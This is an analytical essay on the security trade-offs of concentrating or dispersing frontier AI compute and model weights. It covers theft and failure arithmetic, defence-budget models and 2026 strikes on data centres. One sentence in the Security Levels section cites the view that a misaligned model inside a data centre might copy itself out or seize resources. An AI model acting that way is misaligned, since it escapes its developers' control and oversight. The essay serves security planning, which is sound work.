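# Concentrated or dispersed AI compute as a security strategy

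## Chips, weights, staff and utilities can be concentrated separately

A handful of companies train and run the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a large city. These developers, and the governments that regulate or defend them, must decide how many sites should hold the most important computing power and how far apart those sites should be. They can concentrate it at a few sites, where guards and engineers can watch all of it, or disperse it across many, far enough apart that one event should not hit them all. The decision affects the security of the chips, which cost billions of dollars and take a long time to replace, and of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove the safety training that the developer added.

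### What a frontier campus contains

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, treats a group of buildings as one data centre, or campus, if they share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The buildings contain racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which flows to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, gas turbines on the site or both, with diesel generators as backup for outages. The plans for one of Anthropic's campuses include 238 of these generators, according to Epoch AI's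 *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a data center's computers into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips that train and run models, and the storage zone holds data and saved models. Users and outside networks connect through the access zone, while administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to separate guidance. A campus can be strong in some of these areas and weak in others. For example, good network security does not protect a transformer outside the fence.

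As of November 2026, the largest operating campus is Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives New Carlisle a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Its lead over the next largest campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, is therefore uncertain. Microsoft plans about 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin by 2028, and by Epoch AI's count the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

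Nobody can build at this scale in secret, because the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and thousands of construction workers from many firms pass through each site.

### Training, internal research and public serving

Developers do three kinds of work at these campuses, often side by side. Training produces the weights by having many chips work on one job, repeatedly adjusting the numbers and exchanging results over fast links. In internal research use, staff and their AI agents run experiments, fine-tune trained models and use the newest ones on the developer's own problems. Public serving, also called inference, means answering customers' requests, and every group of chips that does this needs a working copy of the weights in its memory. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's report on protecting weights, also considered on-premises deployment,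 in which another organisation runs the model independently.

Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, some of which use small models whose theft would matter far less than theft of the final model.

Chatbots do not need chips near their users, because distance adds little to the time a language model takes to answer. On Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. Driverless cars and AI-driven video games may need nearby chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) puts more weight on location for serving, which it treats as benefiting from being near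 users because answers must arrive quickly, and treats training as far less tied to place. The stronger commercial reason to serve a model from many campuses is that demand can outgrow the chips at any one of them.

### Three ways for a data centre to fail its owner

Security engineers classify failures by the security property lost, such as confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read the data. Google and other companies lost confidentiality in Operation Aurora, a cyberattack in which intruders used targeted phishing to get at trade secrets.

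Integrity means that data and systems remain as their owners intended. NotPetya, malware that destroyed the data on the machines it infected, broke the integrity of systems at many organisations, and RAND cites an estimated total cost above $10 billion. It also put those machines out of service, so a purer example would be a small, unnoticed change to training data or weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, warned that such covert sabotage might gradually degrade a developer's models and use up resources before anyone found it.

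Availability means that the systems work when someone needs them. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage.

A company can rebuild a burnt data hall, at great cost and after a delay, but it cannot take back stolen model weights. It may not even learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

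### Four separate choices

A developer chooses separately whether to concentrate or disperse its chips, the copies of its weights, the people with access and the utilities that keep a site running.

AI developers use chips where power is available, often at sites someone else owns. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of both New Carlisle and Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI campus. One developer's computing can therefore span sites with several owners, each with its own guards and administrators.

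Weights take up little space compared with chips. RAND put frontier models at terabytes, which fit on a few storage drives, so the number of places that hold them depends more on policy than on floor space, at least until the developer starts serving the model to the public. Weights can also be spread too widely to be safe even when few campuses hold the chips. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own machines and laptops.

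Staff rarely live where the chips are. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on top-level AI security, thought it extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to remote data centres, and said that none of them wants to. A developer with a single campus may therefore still have researchers in a distant city, working over a network link that needs protection. Developers also choose how many people have access to the weights, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about this number. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Know-how is harder to confine than weights because it sits in code, documents, conversations and memory. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it is hard to centralise in the way that works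 for a file of weights.

Utilities can be more or less concentrated than the campuses they supply. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines at the site and add a grid connection later, which would give one campus two sources of power. Two campuses hundreds of kilometres apart, however, may depend on the same gas pipeline.

Suppose a developer rents chips at twelve campuses. Ten of them serve older models to the public and run small experiments. The newest model, still unreleased, exists only at the other two, and sixty people may work with it directly. The developer's chips are dispersed, but its most valuable weights are concentrated. If all twelve campuses draw on one regional grid, its power supply is concentrated too, perhaps without anyone having planned it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar layout.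 A secure network may span many sites and offices, while each "weight enclave", the isolated part where systems with direct access to the weights run, stays inside one facility. Developers already treat their newest models differently from the rest. In August 2026, as it prepared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its higher-capability models, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

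### Security Levels 1 to 5

RAND's 2024 report rates the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attacker it should stop. It describes each class of attacker by the number of people, the time and the money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these classes unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
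| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

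An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it. Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but RAND put them in the same class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Thiergart would also count AI systems as possible insiders, since a misaligned model inside a data centre might try to copy itself out or take control of resources. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the operation is for the state behind it. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, while SL5 covers only the handful they value most.

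RAND describes the higher security levels more cautiously, saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Its experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Developers do not publish their levels, and an estimate that old is a poor guide to their current ones.

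RAND's scale measures only resistance to theft, not integrity or availability, so a site could in principle meet SL5 and still lose power if a drone hit its substation. The SL5 benchmark ranks security well above availability. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

### The fortress and the case against it

"Fortress" is the informal name for one way of making all four choices. A developer keeps its frontier chips, its weights and the people who handle them behind one perimeter, on a single campus or very few, and hardens the site heavily. Hardening means making a site harder to enter, damage or spy on, with measures such as reinforced buildings, guards, drone jamming and air defence. Hardening is separate from concentration, since a developer could harden twenty sites or leave its only site poorly guarded. Advocates of the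 fortress combine the two because the same money and skilled guards can protect one site better than twenty.

The case for concentration starts with preventing theft. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the worst-guarded one, so every site that holds a copy must be as well guarded as the best. RAND advised developers to gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. Its higher security levels also require developers to keep reducing the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could get in or get data out. Thiergart made the related argument that more complicated systems offer more openings. Vetted staff, shielded rooms and people with experience of foreign intelligence services are scarce, and a developer that spreads them over many campuses may end up with no campus that could withstand an attack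 by a state. Advocates add that the theft of a model cannot be undone, while insurance and spare capacity can soften the loss of a building, and that a government can defend a few known places against air attack more easily than dozens.

Advocates of dispersal argue that a campus is easy to find and attack. Its cooling plant shows up on satellite images, and an attacker can stop the computing by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, without touching a chip. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect a site's power infrastructure. Thiergart suggested that if AI systems come to do much of AI research themselves, a developer that loses days or weeks to sabotage at the wrong moment might never catch up. Advocates of dispersal accept that theft is a grave danger and that putting a country's frontier computing on one site guards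 the weights well, but they object that it also gives an enemy a single target. They would instead protect the weights by limiting where they go and how fast data can leave, and spread the chips across regions and grids.

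## Why adding sites lowers the risk of losing everything and raises the risk of theft

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, but an enemy must knock out every site to leave a developer with no computing. Anything that must stay secret and also survive has this problem. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) noted that an encryption key is safest from thieves in one well-guarded place, but that a single accident there can destroy it, and copies elsewhere give intruders more chances to steal it. He proposed splitting the key so that a thief would need several pieces.

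Engineers call a system that fails as soon as any part fails a series system, and one that fails only when all its parts do a parallel system. Five campuses that each hold the weights form a series system for secrecy and a parallel system for survival. The arithmetic that follows shows how both risks change with the number of sites. Its probabilities are round, illustrative numbers, not estimates of the risk at a real campus.

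### A thief needs one breach

Suppose that attackers have a 2% chance of stealing the weights from any given site in a year, and that what happens at one site does not affect the others. A single site keeps its weights with probability 0.98. Two sites both keep them with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604, and each further site multiplies the figure by 0.98 again. For n sites with a breach probability of p at each, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

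chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 2%, the probability is 2% for one site, 9.6% for five and 33% for twenty. When there are few sites, it is close to n times p, so each of the first few adds almost two percentage points.

The risk of theft grows with each added year as it does with each added site. If a model's weights stay worth stealing for two years and each site has a 2% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is 18% with five sites and 4% with one.

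The n in the formula counts only the sites where an intruder could find a usable copy. The developer in the earlier example keeps its newest model at two of its twelve campuses, so n is 2 for that model and the yearly risk is 4%. When the developer asks how many campuses an enemy would have to destroy, n is 12.

The formula also treats every site as equally hard to break into, which is unlikely when several companies own them. If four sites each have a 2% chance of a break-in and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one break-in is 17%, and an attacker who can tell which site is weakest will target it.

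The theft formula also assumes that sites are independent, which overstates the risk when they share weaknesses. Suppose half of each site's 2% risk comes from a flaw common to all five, such as an administrator's password that opens every site. A thief who finds it can take five copies, but one is enough, so the chance of theft is 5.9% rather than 9.6%. As long as each site's own risk stays at 2%, shared weaknesses can only bring the total below the formula's figure. Links between sites may, however, raise each site's own risk, which the formula takes as given.

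### Losing everything takes a failure at every site

Suppose the chance q that a strike, a grid failure or a disaster puts a site out of action during the year is 3%. A developer with one site then has a 3% chance of losing all its computing. With five sites that fail independently, the chance is q⁵, or about 1 in 41 million.

A figure that small is not credible, because it rests on the assumption that nothing can disable two sites together. A common-cause failure is a single event or fault that disables several supposedly independent parts. *Reliability Analysis for Physically Separated Redundant System* discusses external causes, such as fire, explosion and flooding, and treats physical separation as the way to prevent these failures. Separation does less against causes that distance does not weaken, such as a faulty software update or a regional fuel shortage.

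The simplest way to include such causes is to suppose that a fraction β of each site's failure probability comes from something that disables all the sites at once, while the rest stays independent. Then, to a close approximation,

chance that all sites fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

With β at one tenth, the first term is 0.003 and the second, for five sites, is about 0.00000001. The chance of losing everything is therefore about 3 in 1,000, more than 100,000 times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding sites cannot push the risk below 0.003, because the first term does not contain n. To lower the risk noticeably, a developer that already has five sites has to reduce β, for instance by putting some of its campuses on a different grid. Halving β halves the risk.

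| Sites | Theft from at least one | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of q is shared | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.09% | 0.37% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.003% | 0.30% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 0.30% | 14% |
| 20 | 33% | practically nil | 0.30% | 46% |

Most of the protection against total loss comes from the second site. Adding it cuts that risk by 2.6 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by just under 2 points. A third site cuts the risk of total loss by another 0.07 points and raises the risk of theft by 1.9. On these numbers, a developer that considers theft more than about a third worse than total loss should stay at one site, and a developer should want a third site only if it considers total loss at least 27 times as bad as theft. This comparison assumes the developer keeps the weights at every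 site, and it ignores the value of saving part of the capacity, which is much of the benefit of dispersal.

### The average loss stays at 3%

If a developer divides its computing equally among n sites, each holds 1/n of the total and fails with probability q. The expected loss is n × (1/n) × q = q. If q is 3%, the expected loss is 3% of capacity whether there are one, five or twenty sites. This holds even when sites share causes of failure, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent.

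Dispersal narrows the spread around that average. With one campus, the developer loses nothing in 97 years out of 100 and everything in the other three. With five independent campuses, it loses nothing with probability 86%, a fifth of its capacity with probability 13%, and two fifths with probability 0.8%. It loses more than half about once in 3,900 years. The standard deviation of the yearly loss falls from 17 percentage points of capacity to under 8. However, the developer loses some capacity more often, about one year in seven instead of three in 100.

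Whether that is a good trade depends on the work. A company that answers customers' questions from five campuses can send a failed campus's traffic to the other four and serve everybody a little more slowly. A government that fears falling behind a rival after one strike will care a good deal about not losing everything at once. But if a developer trains a single model across all five campuses and needs every one of them at every step, the run stops whenever any campus fails. The chance of that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14% a year, compared with 3% if the same chips were in one place. For that job, dispersal reduces the availability its advocates hoped to protect.

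Spare capacity restores the advantage of dispersal. If the run can continue on any four of the five campuses, it stops only when two or more fail, which happens with probability 0.85%. Four campuses must then be able to do the whole job, so the developer has to buy a quarter more computing than the job needs. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, make the same distinction. They work out separately when dividing a system is worthwhile if it has no spare capacity, if it can run on any single part, and if it needs some fixed number of its parts.

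### Dividing a fixed defence budget

To hold p at 2% for every site, the developer must pay for full protection at each one, so five sites cost five times as much to guard as one. Advocates of the fortress doubt that anyone can do this, because vetted staff and shielded rooms are scarce. The alternative is to fix the total budget and let each site's protection shrink as the number of sites grows.

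This needs a rule that turns effort into a probability. Economists who study conflict often use a ratio, in which an attacker who spends effort a on a site with defence d gets in with probability

chance of breach = a / (a + d)

If the attacker and the developer put in equal effort, the odds of a breach are even, and each further unit of defence reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. If the attacker has 1 unit of effort and the developer puts 49 units into defending a single site, the chance of a breach is 1/50, or 2%, as in the earlier example. If the developer spreads the 49 units evenly over five sites, each site gets 9.8.

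An attacker who puts everything into one of the five sites succeeds with probability 1/10.8, or 9.3%. An attacker who spends a fifth of a unit on each site has a 0.2/(0.2 + 9.8) chance at each, which is still 2% because both budgets are divided by five, and gets into at least one with probability 9.6%. Against either attacker, splitting the defense budget makes theft between four and five times as likely.

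The result is far worse if the attacker can bring its full unit of effort to every site. Each breach then has a probability of 9.3%, and the chance of at least one is 38%. However, this attacker makes five units of effort in total, and five units against a single site would also have had a 9.3% chance (5/54). An attacker who must make a separate effort at each site therefore gains about fourfold from dispersal. Comparing 38% with the 2% chance for one unit against a single site is fair only if effort made once counts at every site. Hausken (2019) separates such general effort from special effort, which counts at one asset only. A set of hacking tools might be an example of general effort. If the tools rely on one flaw that all five sites share, however, they will tend to work at all of them or none, and the chance of at least one breach drops back towards 9.3%. The full 38% applies only if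 the effort is reusable and the attempts succeed or fail independently.

A defence can also protect every site at once. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, compared spending on individual targets with spending that covers all of them, such as border security or intelligence. In a case study of critical assets in Wisconsin, they found budgets that were in some cases substantially better than the historical one. A developer might similarly vet staff who work across sites or review software that every site runs. Suppose that half of the 49 units protects all five sites and the developer divides the other half equally among them. Each site then has a defence of 24.5 + 4.9, or 29.4.

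| Attacker | One site, 49 units | Five sites, 9.8 units each | Five sites, half the budget shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts 1 unit into one site | 2.0% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Splits 1 unit evenly | 2.0% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| Brings 1 unit to every site | 2.0% | 38% | 15% |

The share of the budget that must be divided among sites therefore matters more than the number of sites. If none of the budget had to be divided, five sites would be no riskier than one against an attacker who picks a single target. *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections* (2023) cautions that most models in this field assume one measure covers every target, which may not be realistic. Guards and shielded rooms protect only their own site.

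To bring the risk of theft at five sites back to 2% with no shared protection, the developer would need about 49 units at each site, or 245 in all, against an attacker who picks one site. Against an attacker who brings full effort to every site, it would need about 247 at each, or about 25 times the single site's budget in total. Spending unevenly raises the risk. If the developer puts 11 units into each of four sites and 5 into the last, an attacker who can see this has a 1/6 (17%) chance of getting into the last.

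The same rule works for strikes, if the developer has a separate 49 units for jamming, air defence and reinforced buildings. An attacker with 1 unit has a 2% chance of destroying a lone campus, and with it all the developer's capacity. If the developer has five campuses with 9.8 units each, even an attacker who sends 1 unit to each has only about a 7 in a million chance of destroying them all, as long as the outcomes are independent. But the average loss no longer stays constant, because that attacker expects to destroy 9.3% of the developer's capacity, up from 2% with a lone campus. An enemy with enough cheap drones to attack every site at once therefore benefits from the thinner defences, though it is still very unlikely to destroy everything.

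### Which site the attacker chooses

In the economics of public goods, Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named the idea that the worst-defended part sets the level of protection for the whole. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much protection as its least generous member provides, as when islanders each maintain one stretch of a sea wall. The best-shot rule instead sets protection by the most generous member's contribution. Hirshleifer was writing about separate people who each decide what to contribute, which fits a developer that rents space from several landlords better than one that owns all its campuses.

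In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the idea to computer systems and found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, provided that security costs some of them more than others. This effect comes from the parties' incentives, not from the accumulation of chances that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ describes. The party for whom security is most expensive sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a party for whom it is very expensive. When all the parties are identical, their number makes no difference. Varian also found that a liability rule can correct much of this problem. If a party is liable for a failure only when it falls below a set standard of care, each has reason to meet the standard. A developer could try to write such a standard into its leases, although a landlord's liability would do little to make up for a theft.

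*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005), which summarises joint work with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, models an attacker who sees the defences and then chooses one target. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each target. Hardening one site pushes attacks towards the others, so a site can be too secure. A developer that very heavily guards the campus serving its old models may send the attacker to the campus that holds the new one. Separate owners who each protect only their own property end up in a race and spend more than makes sense for the group, because part of the spending only moves the attack to another owner. Rented AI campuses may not follow this pattern, because the tenant bears most of the harm when weights leak and the landlord has less reason to race.

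Bier's result for large numbers of targets applies most directly to weights. When there are many targets of equal value, the chance that an attacker will choose any particular one shrinks towards zero while the cost of guarding it stays the same, so a single defender does best to guard none of them. Spending makes sense only when the defender can focus it on a few attractive targets. A developer can make this possible by keeping its newest weights at only a few sites. If the developer with twelve campuses has 49 units to spend on security and all twelve hold the newest model, each gets about 4 units, and an attacker who picks one succeeds with probability 20%. If only two hold it and share the budget, that probability falls to 3.9%.

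In the simplest version of Bier's model, the attacker always attacks something. In a later version, the attacker weighs the expected prize against the resources an attack would use up and the retaliation it might bring, and doesn't attack if the prize is too small. This gives the single fortified site an advantage that the ratio rule leaves out. An attacker who requires odds of at least 5% would leave the single site alone at 2% but attack the five sites at 9.3%. A state that wants frontier weights badly enough would attack even at 2%.

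Theorists disagree about how an attacker will divide its effort. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, write the ratio rule in the general form aʳ/(aʳ + dʳ), where a higher r leaves less to luck. Derek Clark and Kai Konrad had shown that at r = 1, the version used above, the attacker should spread its effort over every target. When the stronger side always wins, the attacker should pick one target at random. Kovenock and colleagues tested both predictions with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University, who used tokens to attack or defend four targets. Contrary to the theory, attackers under the r = 1 rule went for at most one target more than half the time and for all four less than a quarter of the time. They may have concentrated their effort because one success was enough. The students' behavior is weak evidence about intelligence services,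 and in the worked example the attacker's choice moves the risk only from 9.3% to 9.6%.

The assumption that the attacker makes only one attempt matters more. If a leading cyber power can mount as many SL4-class operations a year as RAND thinks, its campaign looks more like full effort at every site than one unit of effort divided among them. SL5-class operations are rare, so the single-attack model fits them better.

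An earlier paper, Kovenock and Roberson's *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2010), models a contest in which both sides commit their forces at the same moment, unseen by each other, and the larger force wins each target for certain. With n targets, the defender can expect a net gain only if its valuation of success, divided by the attacker's, exceeds n when the attacker needs only one target, or 1/n when the attacker needs them all. For five sites, this means the developer must value keeping the weights more than five times as highly as the thief values getting them. Against an enemy who wants to destroy all five, a ratio above one fifth is enough. To prevent theft, the defender must guard every site or give up on all of them, while to prevent total destruction it does best to guard at most one, chosen at random. Guarding a random site works only if the enemy doesn't know which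 one it is, and air defences are hard to hide.

### Paying for more sites or for better guards

A new site also uses up money that could have gone into protection. The reliability specialists Gregory Levitin and Kjell Hausken have built a long series of models around this choice. In *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (2008), the defender divides one budget between adding elements and protecting each one, and the attacker spreads its effort evenly over all or some of the elements. Levitin and Hausken measure the damage as unsupplied demand, the part of the required output that the surviving elements cannot deliver. Including the cost of new sites in the theft example makes dispersal look a little worse. If each site after the first costs 2 of the 49 units, five sites have 41 left to share, and an attacker who picks one gets in with probability 10.9% instead of 9.3%.

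The value of r, called contest intensity in this literature, matters much more. With r = 2, a well-defended site is nearly safe. The risk is 0.04% for a single site and 1% for five sites, about 25 times as high. With r = ½, money buys little security and much of the outcome depends on luck. A single site's risk is 12.5%, while five sites face 24% from an attacker who picks one and 49% from an attacker who spreads its effort. Advocates of the fortress are in effect assuming a high r, so that concentrating the budget at one site can keep out nearly all attackers. The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states were describing conditions in which spending on protection reduces risk much less. Under those conditions, even one fortress would be a poor place to keep weights, though five would be worse. Hausken and Levitin also allow that dividing a system may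 change contest intensity, so r at a small site may differ from r at a large one.

Accidents need separate treatment because only attackers seek out the least defended site. In *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, Levitin and Hausken consider a system that faces both accidents and attacks and survives as long as one element does. Some protections work against both threats and some against only one. If grid failures and storms accounted for 2 of the 3 points in q, a developer that spent its whole budget on drone jamming could never get a lone campus's risk below 2%, whereas a second campus on another grid would reduce the risk from both accidents and attacks.

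These models mostly concern damage, where extra elements can only help the defender, apart from their cost. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) deals with theft and destruction together. Its method splits the data into blocks stored separately, so that a thief must collect every one, and keeps reserve copies of each because losing any block would ruin the data. With the earlier probabilities, five blocks at five sites would give a thief a chance of about 3 in a billion, but the chance of losing some block would be 14% each year. Two copies of each block, at ten sites, would cut the chance of loss to 0.45% and raise the thief's chance only to about 1 in 10 million. The method suits weights in storage, but an intruder who reaches chips that are answering customers finds a complete working copy.

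## Strikes on data centres in 2026 and what copies elsewhere saved

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck working data centres, which allows a first check of the case for dispersal against real attacks rather than illustrative arithmetic. Connor Martin, who studies technology and national security, argued for dispersal in October in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

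Martin gives three reasons data centres are easy to attack. They are large, typically about 100,000 square feet and often far more at an AI campus. They cannot move, and most stand above ground, where they are hard to conceal. Their systems also depend on one another, so damage to power distribution or cooling can stop a building whose servers still work, according to Mint's account of his argument. He adds that an owner cannot quickly replace a data centre because building one takes so much money and labour.

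If these premises are all true, a developer with everything at one campus could lose everything until it rebuilds. The 2026 attacks support some of the premises much better than others.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, and started a fire. In its first message to customers, quoted by 404 Media in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon said firefighters had shut off power to the building and its generators. It expected to need several hours to reconnect the building. The backup generators, which protect the site against a grid failure, therefore could not keep it running.

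Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The Slovenian newspaper *Delo* noted in *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* that nobody knows whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Amazon reported structural damage to its buildings as well as the power loss and water damage.

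Customers lost the use of rented computers, file storage and databases, and of the console for managing them. Several large UAE banks reported interruptions to their apps and phone lines. The National, in *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), cautioned at the time that the cause of the banks' interruptions was unclear. Six weeks later, Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, counted the banks among those affected, along with two payment firms and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem.

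Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew with each announcement. It first expected repairs to take "several hours", but by 3 March it expected them to take at least a day. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from MongoDB, which runs databases in Amazon's data centres. On 15 September Amazon permanently stopped trying to recover part of the data.

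Martin describes the loss as data that customers held only at two of the damaged facilities. Amazon's notices, which Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) sets out, describe a wider loss in Bahrain. Amazon could not restore anything that existed only in its Bahrain region, which consisted of several sites. In the UAE, it could not restore data that existed only in one of the region's three zones, and it was still working on the other two. It promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027 and gave no date for the return of service in the UAE.

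Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other parts of the world, either from backups or by copying data while they could still reach it. It gave no percentage, and it has a commercial interest in reporting a successful recovery. Still, events in Bahrain make the claim plausible. After one zone was damaged in March, Amazon urged customers to move out, and most did before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to Arab48's *"أمازون ويب سيرفيسز" تفشل في استعادة منشآتها السحابية المتضررة في البحرين* (2026). By September, MongoDB was telling customers that it could no longer move, back up or restore databases in Bahrain.

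The second Bahrain zone therefore kept the data available only for some weeks, but that was long enough for customers to copy it abroad. If an enemy had hit both zones on the same night, only customers who already had a copy elsewhere would have kept their data.

### Why neighbouring sites failed together

A cloud "region" is a group of data centres in one area, divided into "availability zones" of one or more separate data centres each. Christian explains that the zones back one another up against local trouble such as a fire or a power cut. Customers who want a copy outside the region have to arrange it themselves.

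Keeping copies in several zones of one region protects against local trouble, such as a fire in one building. An enemy may well attack several zones, however, and all the zones in a region lie within range of much the same weapons. The March strikes took out two of the three UAE zones. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) cites Renu Raman, founder of Proximal Cloud, as saying that several backups in one region reduce routine outages but leave a single blast radius that is easy to target.

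An enemy whose weapons cover the whole region raises β, the term in the earlier formula for the share of each site's risk that comes from a common cause. Adding a fourth zone to the region would have made little difference, because protection depends on the distance between sites relative to the attacker's range. Engineers had chosen that distance with fires and power cuts in mind.

Government agencies, banks and health providers in the Gulf often have to store their data within national borders by law, which kept some copies within range of the same strikes. Christian describes these organisations as stuck, because they could not legally move to a region that still worked and had to wait for the local one to recover. Some may now ask for rules that allow foreign backups, although data held abroad also comes within reach of foreign courts. Ukrainian providers have used servers in the European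 Union for backups, according to Mint, while Russia's strict localisation rules leave Russian companies fewer options.

### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres

Six months after the Gulf strikes, Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (CNews, 2026) lists the targets the Russian Defence Ministry has claimed. In September they included the Kyiv data centre of the cloud provider De Novo, two sites the ministry linked to the Ukrainian military's internet traffic and the security services' communications, and, at the end of the month, several telecoms facilities. A bank's data centre in Kyiv followed in early October. The latest target listed is a data centre in the city of Dnipro, which drones hit on the night of 2 December.

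The ministry, which represents one side in the war, says that all the data centres served Ukraine's armed forces or intelligence services. CNews had no information on how badly the Dnipro site was damaged. The effects on civilians are better documented. Some Ukrainian data centres suspended operations and one attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet, according to Reuters reporting in Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving its digital infrastructure underground.

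In March, De Novo's chief executive, Maksym Ageyev, criticised the "magical thinking" of customers who imagine a cloud service to be somewhere beyond physics and war (Ageyev, 2026, *Drone Attack on AWS Data Centers. Why Cloud Architecture Matters*). Six months later, Russia claimed responsibility for a strike on the company's data centre.

Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. President Zelensky did not claim the strikes outright but said Ukraine answers attacks on its data centres "in mirror-like fashion".

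| Date | Yandex site | Reported size | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Tens of thousands of servers | The whole site |
| 9 October | Kaluga | 63 megawatts in the original design | Several modules |
| 11 October | Vladimir | 40 to 50 megawatts | The whole site |

The drones damaged three of Yandex's data centres in four days, out of four in Russia according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. The Sasovo site stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant under British sanctions, and it was unclear whether the drones were aimed at the plant or the data centre, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

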